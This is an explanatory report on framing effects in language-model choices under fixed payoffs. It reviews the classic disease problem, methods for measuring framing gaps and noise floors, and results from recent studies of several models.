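# Framing effects on language-model decisions when the rewards stay the same

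## What a frame is, and what it means to hold the rewards fixed

A framing effect is a change in someone's choice caused by describing the decision differently while the options stay the same. Psychologists have documented framing effects in people for more than four decades, and researchers now look for them in large language models. In a typical experiment, the researcher keeps the options and their payoffs fixed, rewrites the text around them, and counts how often the model chooses differently.

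### The 1981 disease problem

The best-known example is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to pick one of two programmes against it. One group of 152 read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and a second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths.

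| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected number of survivors is 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200, the same as the sure option. If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of programmes. The share choosing the sure option still fell from 72% to 22%, and this difference of 50 percentage points is the framing gap.

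Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of risky choice. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option. Losing 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

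The size of the effect varies a lot. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent rerun in which 71% took the sure option under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording, a gap of 16 points. Participants read both versions in succession, and the figures cover only the 53% who passed a comprehension check, so the results are only loosely comparable with those from 1981.

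### Wordings, stories and characters in a prompt

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of a problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. An experimenter working with a language model controls only the text, so in this report a frame is the way a text describes a decision.

Equivalent framing describes the same outcomes in different words. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models an outbreak problem like the one from 1981. The safe option read "200 people are saved for certain" in one version and "400 people will die for certain" in the other.

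Narrative framing changes the story around a task but keeps its rules and payoffs the same. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same structure. The model plays a student tracing a disease on a tropical island, a support engineer with an urgent IT fault, or a detective looking for a stolen diamond. Each game has four stages and lets the model read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move between locations. Unlike the two wordings of the disease problem, which describe one event, these stories describe different events and share only the structure of the decision.

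A persona is an identity or character that the prompt tells the model to adopt. Wang and colleagues wrote ten, among them a "methodical and thorough" investigator and one who "prefers learning through conversation". They described each persona in about 80 words and kept the descriptions identical across the three games while they changed the task instructions. This let them estimate the persona's influence separately from the story's.

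### Why one prompt can yield different choices

A chat model's system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer or experimenter places before the user's message, and it often contains the persona. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes game experiments in which every prompt begins "You are a rational agent playing a strategic game for real payoffs", followed by the game, the payoffs, the history of earlier rounds and a request for a decision. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, left the system prompt empty, so their models received only the scenario.

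A model's answer also involves chance. At each step the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the top scores. If the model must answer "A" or "B", and the score of A exceeds that of B by d, the probability of A is

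P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

When d = 1, the model answers A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, 81% at 0.7 and 97% at 0.3. At temperatures near zero, it almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, although small numerical differences on a provider's servers can still change the answer when the scores are close.

Wang and Zhang ran their models at a temperature of 0.3, Wang and colleagues at 0.7, and Chandramouli and Gernand at 1.0, so that repeated runs could differ. The same shift in the scores can look large or negligible depending on the temperature, which has nothing to do with the frame. If a rewording moves d from +1 to −1, the share choosing A drops by 46 percentage points at 1.0 and by 93 at 0.3. If it moves d from 3 to 1, the share drops by 22 points at 1.0 and by under 4 at 0.3. A single changed answer is even weaker evidence of a framing effect because it may be due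 to chance, so experimenters repeat each prompt many times.

### Rewards, policies and what the model has been told to want

A task's reward structure consists of the available actions, their consequences, and the rule that assigns a payoff to each action or outcome. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) specifies its reward structure in full. Four players (an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen) each choose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. A payoff function gives each player a number for each of the 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of actions. Because the game lasts one round, nothing else needs to be specified.

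Holding the rewards fixed in a longer task also requires keeping the task's limits the same. In the games of Wang and colleagues, the model has a limited number of turns per stage, can consult each source only once per stage, and keeps only its last answer between stages. Two stories with equal prizes but different turn limits would not have the same reward structure, because an action that is worth taking under one limit might waste time under the other.

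A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, written π(a | x), the probability of action a in situation x. For a language model, x is the entire prompt, including any story around the payoffs. A framing effect means that π(a | x₁) differs from π(a | x₂) when x₁ and x₂ describe the same reward structure. A program that received only the payoff numbers could not show a framing effect, because x₁ and x₂ would be the same input. Simple reward-based learners such as Q-learning are close to this case, since they estimate the value of each action from the rewards it brings.

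In most of these experiments, the payoffs are only text in the prompt. Nobody pays the model, even if the prompt says the payoffs are real. Holding the rewards fixed therefore usually means holding the stated rewards fixed, and these don't determine what a player should aim for. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player who wants the most points for itself should defect, since that earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who wants the largest total for the pair should cooperate, since that makes the total 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. If an experimenter gave one model the selfish aim and another the joint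 aim, the two could choose differently every time, even though both followed their instructions perfectly and the payoffs stayed the same.

An objective instruction tells the model what to aim for, while a persona gives it an identity. "You are a sailor" assigns an identity without changing the stated goal, whereas "You care only about profit" changes the goal. Published personas often do both. Manoranjan and Gaikwad gave each role a short account of its identity and motivations in one condition, and in the other kept the role labels but told the agents only to act strategically. This comparison is a fair test of whether a role with its own motives can outweigh a payoff table, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the identity and how much from the motives. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), "persona" refers to an instruction to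 behave selfishly or cooperatively, which is an objective instruction as defined here.

Telling a model its objective also does not guarantee that the model will pursue it, since the instruction is itself text that a model may respond to in unexpected ways. In those same experiments, two of the five models, Qwen and Grok, cooperated more under the selfish instruction than under the cooperative one at every payoff size.

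Some phrases can both frame a decision and imply a goal. "You are a rational agent" describes a character, but to an economist it also implies maximizing one's own payoff. Many prompts state no goal. The disease problem asks only which programme the reader would favour, so the reader has to supply a standard for choosing, and even a persona as innocent as the sailor could suggest one. In the cleanest comparison, every prompt states the objective in the same words, whatever the frame.

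### When a changed choice is an inconsistency

The argument that framing effects are irrational rests on a principle called invariance. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman make it a condition on any theory of rational choice that different representations of the same problem should lead to the same preference. If 600 people are at risk, someone who prefers a programme when told that 200 people will live for certain has no evident ground for rejecting it when told that 400 will die.

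Inconsistent choices don't necessarily leave a person worse off, though. The two disease programmes have the same expected number of survivors, so someone who cared only about that number would be indifferent and could switch between them without breaking their own rule. McKenzie and colleagues add that a person may have no settled ranking of the two options, in which case choosing differently under each wording isn't necessarily an error either.

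Other frames do lead people to choose a worse option. In another problem from the 1981 article, 150 people faced two choices at the same time, one between gains and one between losses. The most common pair of answers, chosen by 73%, amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Most people passed over a pair with the same odds that would win $250 or lose $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them took the better one. In a new group, 60% still chose the inferior pair when the stakes were scaled down and some participants played for real.

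The charge of inconsistency also depends on the two descriptions being equivalent. Critics have questioned this even for the disease problem. David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure option better under the gain wording. When he added the word "exactly", the framing effect shrank from 32 points to 16, though the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. The "at least" reading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

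Prompts for language models need the same scrutiny. Wang and Zhang call their two scenarios logically equivalent and support the claim with a table. In both, people vote for option A or B, and those who choose B die if too few others join them. One text includes an explicit statement that whoever chooses A will survive. Readers of the other text have to infer this, and it covers only majorities of more than 50%, so the outcome of an exact tie is unclear. A model that picks A more often under the first text may be responding to the explicit assurance of safety.

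Even logically equivalent descriptions may give a listener different information, because a speaker's choice of words can be evidence. Sher and McKenzie make this argument in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Suppose speakers are more likely to use description A when some background fact C holds than when it does not. Then, by Bayes' rule, C is more probable after a listener hears A than after the listener hears the alternative, B. For example, people tend to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, so the phrase is evidence about the cup's past, although "half full" describes the same amount of water. If C bears on the decision, a sensible listener will take the wording into account. This explains reactions to single figures well, such as a treatment's "85% survival rate". McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that it explains the disease problem, where both options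 are worded as gains or both as losses, and it is unclear why that wording should favour one of them.

Stories leave more room for reasonable inference. People who play the same game under two different names may expect different behavior from the other player, and acting on those expectations can be sensible even though the payoffs are the same. One remedy is to remove the story, as in some of the games in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, which are titled "Two-Player Decision Task" and have actions named Circle and Square. The prisoner's dilemma prompt from the same experiments states that both players defect at the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player gains by changing only their own. Removing that hint would give the model less information without changing any payoff.

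The investigation games of Wang and colleagues keep their stories, and the prompts describe the available actions without recommending any. A model that starts by questioning patients on the island, or by reading manuals at the IT desk, is making a guess that real-world experience would support. Whether the guess is good depends on where the useful clues are in each game.

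## How framing effects are measured under a fixed objective

Any difference between two prompts could change a model's choices, so much of the work in measuring a framing effect is keeping everything except the frame the same, including the instruction that states the objective.

### Controls

Experimenters measure framing effects with matched pairs of prompts that share every fact and differ only in the frame. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, built their pairs from 240 scenarios in which someone faces a serious decision, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. They wrote down each scenario's facts, including the possible benefit and harm, then inserted them into fixed templates. One prompt gives an "80% chance of success" and its partner gives a "20% chance of not succeeding". A program checked that the percentages in each pair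 added up to exactly 100%, and two people checked that neither version made the harm sound worse. Experimenters can also pair longer tasks, such as gridworlds where an agent crosses the same grid for the same rewards under two different stories.

Mirrored scenarios help separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the topic. Chandramouli and Gernand originally described an outbreak and a reserve fund in terms of gains, and a storm and a wildfire in terms of losses. If a model gambled more in the storm and wildfire scenarios, either the loss wording or the topics could be responsible. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a version of each scenario with the same facts in the opposite frame. With every topic in both frames, a general tendency to gamble with forests or equipment no longer affects the comparison.

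Paraphrasing a prompt while keeping its frame shows how often rewording alone changes a model's decisions. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases as a baseline for three small open models in *Framing Matters*. Describing one option more vividly changed between 8.6% and 17.4% of the models' decisions, while plain paraphrases changed between 11.3% and 18.5%. Vivid wording did not change more decisions than paraphrasing in any of the three models, so the 17.4% figure would have been misleading without the baseline. However, more of the changes under vivid wording came with a large shift in the model's answer probabilities.

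Models can also favour an answer because of its position or letter. If the safe option always came first, a habit of picking the first option would look like caution. Chandramouli and Gernand randomized the order on every run, while Hwang and colleagues included every scenario twice with the labels swapped, which doubled their benchmark from 24,070 cases to 48,140. Both methods balance the effect of the habit across frames, but neither removes the habit itself. A model that always answered "A" would pick the safe option about half the time under either frame, so it would appear unaffected by framing.

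Chandramouli and Gernand ran every combination of scenario, version and condition 30 times to average out chance. Each run used a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Finally, the model has to answer in the same format under both frames, and the format affects the result. Zhang and colleagues allowed three recommendations: yes, no and uncertain. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of cases, but 98.1% of those changes were to or from "uncertain". Only 0.63% of all cases switched between yes and no. Without the "uncertain" option, the models would have had to choose yes or no, and the rate of change might have been quite different.

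Some answers also fail to follow the format. Wang and Zhang collected 1,640 responses to each of their two scenarios, and 98 in the first and 166 in the second were neither "A" nor "B". With these included in the total, option B's share rises from 4.3% to 68.8%, a gap of 64.5 points. Excluding them widens the gap to 72 points, from 4.5% to 76.5%. Either calculation is defensible if the researchers say which one they used.

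### The framing gap and its margin of error

If a model takes the safe option in k₁ of n₁ runs under one frame and k₂ of n₂ runs under the other, the framing gap in percentage points is

gap = 100 × (k₁/n₁ − k₂/n₂).

Suppose a model makes 70 safe choices in 100 runs under gain wording and 55 in 100 under loss wording. The gap is 15 points, but another 200 runs would probably give a somewhat different number. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

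√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2 to 28 points. The experiment gives some evidence of a framing effect but leaves its size very uncertain. Four times as many runs would halve the width of the interval.

Running the same prompts more times doesn't test whether the effect would appear in other scenarios. Zhang and colleagues therefore resampled their 240 scenarios 5,000 times, keeping all the results from each scenario together, and recalculated the figures for each sample. Their intervals reflect differences between scenarios, whereas those of Chandramouli and Gernand, who had only four scenarios, mainly reflect differences between runs.

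A small experiment could produce an interval that includes zero even if the frame had a large effect, so such an interval does not show that the frame has no effect. To claim that a frame makes little difference, an experimenter has to set an equivalence threshold, which defines how small a gap counts as little. Chandramouli and Gernand set theirs at 10 points and used three labels. A model is "swayed" if its gap is at least 10 points in either direction and the interval excludes zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

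The model in the example counts as swayed, although its true gap could be well under 10 points. If it had made 66 safe choices under loss wording, the gap would be 4 points with an interval from about −9 to 17, which is inconclusive. With 1,000 runs per frame, the same gap would have an interval from about 0 to 8, which is within the threshold.

### Flip rates and the noise floor

The flip rate is the share of matched cases in which the decision differs between two frames. It means little without the noise floor, the disagreement between repeated runs of the identical prompt. Suppose a model picks the safe option 70% of the time. Two independent runs disagree if the first is safe and the second is not, or the other way round, so the chance of disagreement is

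0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%.

If a researcher changed a word between the two runs and found a 42% flip rate, that would not be evidence that the word mattered.

A real framing effect may raise the flip rate only slightly above the noise floor. If the safe option's share is p under one frame and q under the other, single runs from the two frames disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With p = 0.70 and q = 0.55, this flip rate is 48%. The noise floor is 42% under the first frame and 49.5% under the second, or 45.75% on average, so a framing gap of 15 points adds only 2.25 points to the flip rate. The increase over the average noise floor is always (p − q)².

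One way to reduce the effect of random variation is to run each prompt several times and compare the majority decisions, as Hwang and colleagues did. If a model picks the safe option 70% of the time, the majority decision from 11 runs will be safe about 92% of the time, and two such majority decisions will differ only 14% of the time.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses a different correction for decisions about clinical cases. The researchers ran each unchanged case ten times and took the majority decision as the reference. Their "flip delta" is the share of reworded runs that departed from this reference minus the share of unchanged runs that did. In the example above, these shares are 45% and 30%, so the flip delta equals the 15-point gap.

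This measure is less reliable when a model is nearly undecided. If the model chooses each option half the time, chance determines the majority choice in ten runs. Excluding ties, about 34% of those runs will differ from the majority choice on average, compared with 50% of new runs. This produces a flip delta of 16 points without any framing effect. The problem seems to have been small in the clinical cases, where paraphrases produced no more flips than unchanged prompts.

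Flip rates can detect changes that the framing gap misses. If a new story moves a model from the safe option to the gamble in 10 of 100 scenarios and the other way in another 10, the gap is zero and the flip rate is 20%. But the flip rate alone doesn't show which way the decisions moved. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, make this criticism of experiments in which a user objects to a model's answer, because a single flip rate counts correcting a mistake the same as abandoning a right answer.

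Measured noise floors vary widely. Zhang and colleagues ran a subset of their scenarios three times and found that answers disagreed 7.12% of the time under the same frame, compared with 34.32% across frames. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), rerunning unchanged prompts moved the share choosing an option by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average, depending on the benchmark, while the influences being studied moved it by 12 to 18 points.

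Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which still leaves some noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested how much lowering the temperature helps when models grade other models' answers. Going from 1.0 to 0 cut the flip rate between identical prompts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still had a flip rate of 50%.

A researcher who controls the scoring can eliminate noise between runs. The scorer in *Robust Is Salient* (2026) always selected the highest-scoring option, and identical prompts always gave identical choices. Even a single changed choice could therefore be attributed to the change in the prompt. Each of the two framings changed at least one choice on 30 to 77 of the 108 items, depending on the model.

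### Shares of variance

When an experiment has several stories and personas, researchers often report eta squared (η²), the share of the total variation in behavior that goes with one factor:

η² = SS_effect / SS_total.

SS stands for sum of squares. SS_total is the sum of the squared distances between each observation and the overall average. SS_effect is the same sum with each observation replaced by the average for its story, or for its persona when persona is the factor being studied.

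In a hypothetical experiment, a model spends an average of 30% of its actions talking to characters. One story raises this by 10 points and another lowers it by 10, while one persona raises it by 5 and another lowers it by 5. If nothing else varies, the story accounts for 80% of the variance and the persona for 20%, because 10² is four times 5². If the experimenter replaces the personas with two more extreme ones, which raise and lower the figure by 20 points, the story's share falls to 20% and the persona's rises to 80%, even though the stories have the same effect as before.

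Eta squared depends on how different the chosen stories and personas are. Wang and colleagues calculated it for their three matched investigation games and ten personas. They argue that the comparison tends to understate the effect of stories, because three stories have fewer opportunities to explain variance than ten personas. That is a fair point about the number of stories and personas, but it doesn't address how much they differ. Wang and colleagues deliberately wrote personas that describe personalities and avoid explicit orders such as "always read before talking". Such orders would presumably have made the personas explain more of the variance.

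### Separating preferences from noise

A framing gap doesn't reveal why the choices changed. The model may behave as if it valued different things under the second frame, or it may just choose less consistently. One way to tell these apart is to estimate a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, from a large number of choices. A common assumption is that these choices follow the same formula as a model's sampling, with utilities in place of token scores:

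P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B))),

where U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two options and β, the precision of the choice, takes the place of 1/T. The higher β is, the more often the option with the higher utility wins.

Suppose a model's utility is U = (1 − a)X + aY, where X is the number of tokens it receives, Y is the number its partner receives, and a measures altruism. In one problem, the model can keep 10 tokens and leave the partner nothing, or take 5 and give the partner 8. In a second problem, the first option is the same, but the other gives both players 8.

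| Model | Keeps 10 in the first problem | Keeps 10 in the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original (a = 0.1, β = 1) | 98% | 73% |
| More altruistic (a = 0.3, β = 1) | 75% | 27% |
| Noisier (a = 0.1, β = 0.3) | 75% | 57% |

Choices in the first problem cannot show whether altruism or noise has increased, because either would reduce the share to 75%. In the second problem, greater altruism makes sharing the more common choice, while greater noise only brings the share closer to 50%.

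Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to three games that set a player's own earnings against a partner's earnings and the environment. In one, players contribute to a common fund, and each contributed token returns less than a token to the contributor but more than a token to the pair. In another, contributions help to avert a shared loss. In the third, both players draw on a resource that can run out. The utility function is the same in all three:

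U = (1/10) × {θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E}.

Here X and Y are the players' total earnings and E is the effect on the environment. θₘ is the weight on money, θₐ is the partner's share of that weight, θ_eq is the weight on equality (negative for a model that prefers inequality), and θ_env is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of θₘ, θ_eq and θ_env must add up to 1. Without this rule, doubling all three weights and halving β would leave every choice probability unchanged, so stronger preferences and greater precision would fit the data equally well.

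The choice rule also allows for imperfections besides low precision. A model may give less weight to later rounds, look only one round ahead, tend to repeat its last action, or occasionally pick at random. Abels and colleagues estimated these tendencies together with the preferences. For each candidate set of values, they multiplied together the probabilities of the choices the model made. They ran 100 scenarios per game ten times to see how consistent the choices were, and another 400 once to cover a wider range of trade-offs.

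The method was checked against known answers using 24 personas written for three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Twenty-three personas had intended weights, and the last described someone indifferent to every outcome. The persona descriptions are objective instructions in the terminology used here. One includes the sentence "What matters to you is choosing the option that leaves you materially best off."

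The estimates followed the intended weights fairly closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Personas with an intended altruism of 0 and 1 had average estimates of 0.05 and 0.93. Intermediate values were harder to tell apart, as intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 gave estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The purely environmental persona had an intended environmental weight of 1, but its average estimate in the shared-resource game was only 0.42.

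A model with the intended preferences could still show such departures if it makes errors in carrying out the instructions. To test this, Abels and colleagues fixed the preferences at their intended values, estimated only the imperfections, and predicted choices in held-out scenarios. Estimating both preferences and imperfections gave better predictions in every game. It also predicted individual choices better than estimating preferences while assuming near-perfect play, so both estimates seem to be needed.

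The estimates also depend on the task. Without a persona, all three models valued their own and the other person's money about equally in a set of one-off choices, but gave the partner's money almost no weight in the games. This difference is a reason not to treat the estimated weights as fixed traits of a model, though it isn't a framing effect, because the tasks have different payoffs.

A framing study could fit the same model separately to choices made under two descriptions of one game, and check whether the weights or the precision changed. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so they didn't test this. They also warn that their method isn't guaranteed to separate preferences from decision-making uniquely. For example, a new story might change what a language model expects its partner to do, which could look like a change in altruism.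 They reduced this risk by telling the language models the partner's rule in advance.

### Four ways a "fixed" task can change

First, added information can make a change in the framing gap hard to interpret. In Chandramouli and Gernand's information-card experiment, models could read more about the options before choosing, and most of the new details, such as delays and side effects, counted against the gamble. If the framing gap shrinks after a model reads them, the model may have become less sensitive to the wording, or it may just have more reasons to choose the safer option under both wordings. Cards with a balance of good and bad news about each option would help separate these explanations.

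A second problem is that adding a persona often changes the objective instruction too. To measure the persona's effect separately, an experimenter could test every persona with every objective, so that each comparison changes only one of them.

Renaming actions can change a model's choices even when the actions do the same things. Wang and colleagues replaced the verbs in their games with codes, such as "ACTION_ALPHA" for reading. In the disease story, the share of actions spent talking rose from 31% to 52%, and the share spent reading fell from 29% to 4%. The researchers conclude that the story, rather than the verbs, produces the differences between games. The figures are rough, with only seven sessions per game, but a shift this large means that comparing stories with different action names is a poor way to measure the effect of the story alone.

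The last problem is that the format may change along with the frame. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, a model without cards answered immediately, while a model with cards first chose which to read and then answered in a second turn. The extra turn may explain part of the difference between the two conditions. The conditions with two, three and four cards share a format, so comparisons among them avoid this problem. The form of the question can matter too. Huang and Zhang found that models answering yes or no shifted towards "no" when a user challenged them. If one frame asked for yes or no and the other for A or B, this tendency alone could produce a gap.

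## Choices between options described as gains or as losses

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, tasks from psychology experiments. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, GPT-3 showed a framing effect on the classic problems. That result is hard to interpret because the model's training data may have included those problems and the usual human answers. Several later experimenters therefore wrote new scenarios.

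### Six models with and without extra information

Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from six models. Each of their four scenarios puts 600 units at risk: people, thousands of dollars, pieces of city equipment or hectares of forest. The safe option always keeps 200 units, and the gamble keeps either all 600 or none. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success, so both options keep 200 units on average. In the reserve fund and wildfire scenarios, the prompt gives the chance of success only as a range of 10% to 50%, so the gamble could keep 60 to 300 units on average. Neither option is correct in general, and the experiment tests only whether a model's preference stays the same when the wording changes.

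Before choosing, a model could read some of seven information cards, up to a limit of two, three or four, or it could read none. The cards had names such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and each gave one line about each option. On the timing card for the outbreak, for example, the safe programme works immediately and the gamble takes about two weeks. The models picked their cards by name before seeing the text, and they nearly always took as many as they could.

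The table gives the percentage of safe choices under gain wording and under loss wording, with the framing gap in brackets. Because of rounding, some gaps are a point higher or lower than the difference between the two percentages shown.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 38 (62) | 100 / 89 (11) | 100 / 94 (6) | 100 / 96 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 100 / 59 (41) | 99 / 84 (15) | 100 / 91 (9) | 100 / 94 (6) |
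| Qwen3 235B | 98 / 28 (69) | 98 / 97 (2) | 99 / 93 (7) | 100 / 90 (10) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 / 70 (27) | 98 / 81 (17) | 100 / 91 (9) | 98 / 92 (7) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 / 5 (79) | 99 / 55 (44) | 99 / 71 (28) | 99 / 68 (32) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 / 23 (60) | 96 / 60 (36) | 98 / 38 (59) | 100 / 34 (66) |

Without cards, every model gambled more when the options were worded as losses, as people do. The gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points, and four of the six were larger than the 50-point gap among the students in the 1981 study. Every model had a gap of at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored scenarios, so the choice of topics does not explain the gaps. Across the original text and two paraphrases with the same frame, the no-card gap varied by 7 points in the most consistent model and by 50 in the least consistent. A single figure for a model's sensitivity to framing therefore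 depends partly on the exact sentences used.

With two cards, the gap was smaller in every model. GPT-4.1's gap kept falling and reached 4 points at four cards, with a confidence interval just inside the 10-point threshold. But GPT-4o-mini's gap rose by 30 points between two and four cards, to 66, which is larger than its gap with no cards. The 95% interval for that rise is 18 to 42 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

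The choice of cards doesn't explain the rise either. Only the "Benefits" card points to an advantage of the gamble, and GPT-4o-mini opened it in 41% of runs with two cards and 86% of runs with four. But GPT-4.1 also opened that card more often, in 12% of runs with two cards and 82% with four, and its gap shrank.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all the gap that remained with cards came from one text, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 took the safe option there in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90, while both took it at least 96% of the time in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps are 3 points or less at every card limit. The outbreak text closely resembles the famous disease problem, so the models may have learned the usual response to that problem. They may also react more strongly to deaths than to lost equipment. Chandramouli and Gernand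 tested neither explanation.

That scenario also changes the overall result. The table gives each topic equal weight in both frames. Counting the paraphrases as well gives the mirrored outbreak less weight, which brings GPT-4.1 within the threshold from two cards onward and GPT-4o from three.

### How much of the improvement is real

The cards may narrow the gap without making a model less sensitive to the wording, because most of them count against the gamble and the format also changes (see the previous section). A model that takes the safe option nearly every time under gain wording has little room to take it more often, so anything that makes the gamble less attractive will mostly increase safe choices under loss wording, which narrows the gap.

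Log-odds help distinguish such a narrowing from a real loss of sensitivity. If p is the share of safe choices, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a given shift in log-odds changes the percentage much less near 100% than near 50%. Suppose that loss wording lowers the log-odds by 2.1. A model at 95% under gain wording then drops to 70%, a gap of 25 points. A model at 99% drops only to 92%, a gap of 7 points, even though its log-odds fall by the same amount.

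Chandramouli and Gernand estimated that loss wording lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's log-odds of choosing the safe option by 2.1 both with no cards and with four, although the gap between the wordings over all versions fell from 30 points to 8. The four-card estimate is imprecise (interval 0.7 to 3.4), but it doesn't suggest that the cards weakened the effect of the wording. For GPT-4.1, the estimate fell from 10.1 to 3.7, but estimates of that size are unreliable because the model chose the safe option in every gain-worded run.

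Framing can also change a model's probabilities without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examined Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities as well as a choice. In an edited gain-loss task, Jev took the certain option in all 1,000 runs, so its framing gap was zero. Loss wording still lowered the probability it gave the risky option by an average of 10.7 points, the opposite of the usual human pattern. In the original version of the task, Jev gambled in 15 of 500 loss-worded runs, all with the risky option listed first, and in none of the 500 gain-worded runs. Someone who reads only Jev's choices would notice little of this, but software that passes a case to a human when the probability falls below a cutoff could behave quite differently under the two wordings.

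Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 Penn State students. When students had opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions worded as gains and 49% of those worded as losses, a gap of 19 points when calculated before rounding. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, but the intervals were too wide to tell whether any effect remained.

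The study's design can't establish whether reading more protects people from framing. All the students saw the two gain-worded scenarios first and the two loss-worded ones last, and no topic appeared in both frames. The students also chose how many cards to open. They opened all four in 54% of the gain-worded decisions and only 34% of the later, loss-worded ones, perhaps because they were getting tired. The decisions made after more reading therefore tended to involve different topics and come earlier in the survey.

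### Advice about a single risky action

The experiments above apply the wording to both options, but Zhang and colleagues applied it to only one, a risky action on which the user wants advice. In one of their prompts, someone is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. Every scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. The model gives a recommendation and rates the risk from 1 to 5.

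Across seven models, switching from gain wording to loss wording changed the recommendation in 2,153 cases (32.4%), mostly making it more cautious. The recommendation went from uncertain to no in 1,301 of these cases and from yes to uncertain in another 681, which together make up 92% of the changes.

This is the reverse of what happened in the outbreak and storm scenarios, where loss wording made models gamble more. Psychologists distinguish risky-choice framing, in which a sure option and a gamble are both worded as gains or both as losses, from attribute framing, in which one feature of a single thing is described positively or negatively, making that thing more or less attractive. The startup prompts are closer to attribute framing, so it would be wrong to say in general that loss wording makes models take more risks.

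Sher and McKenzie's argument about what a speaker's words reveal also applies more easily here. A user who mentions the chance of failure may well have doubts about the investment, and an adviser could reasonably take that into account. The prompts don't include the size of the possible profit or loss, so the model has to assume a good deal.

Loss wording raised the models' average risk rating by 0.285 points. The increase was 0.535 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 when it was 80%. Three human raters, who did not know which wording the model had read, also judged that the models' explanations presented the action as riskier after loss-worded prompts, at 3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale.

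GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of cases. The other models ranged from 21.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 33.4% (GPT-5). Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026, changed its recommendation in 22.8% of cases, so newer models have the problem too.

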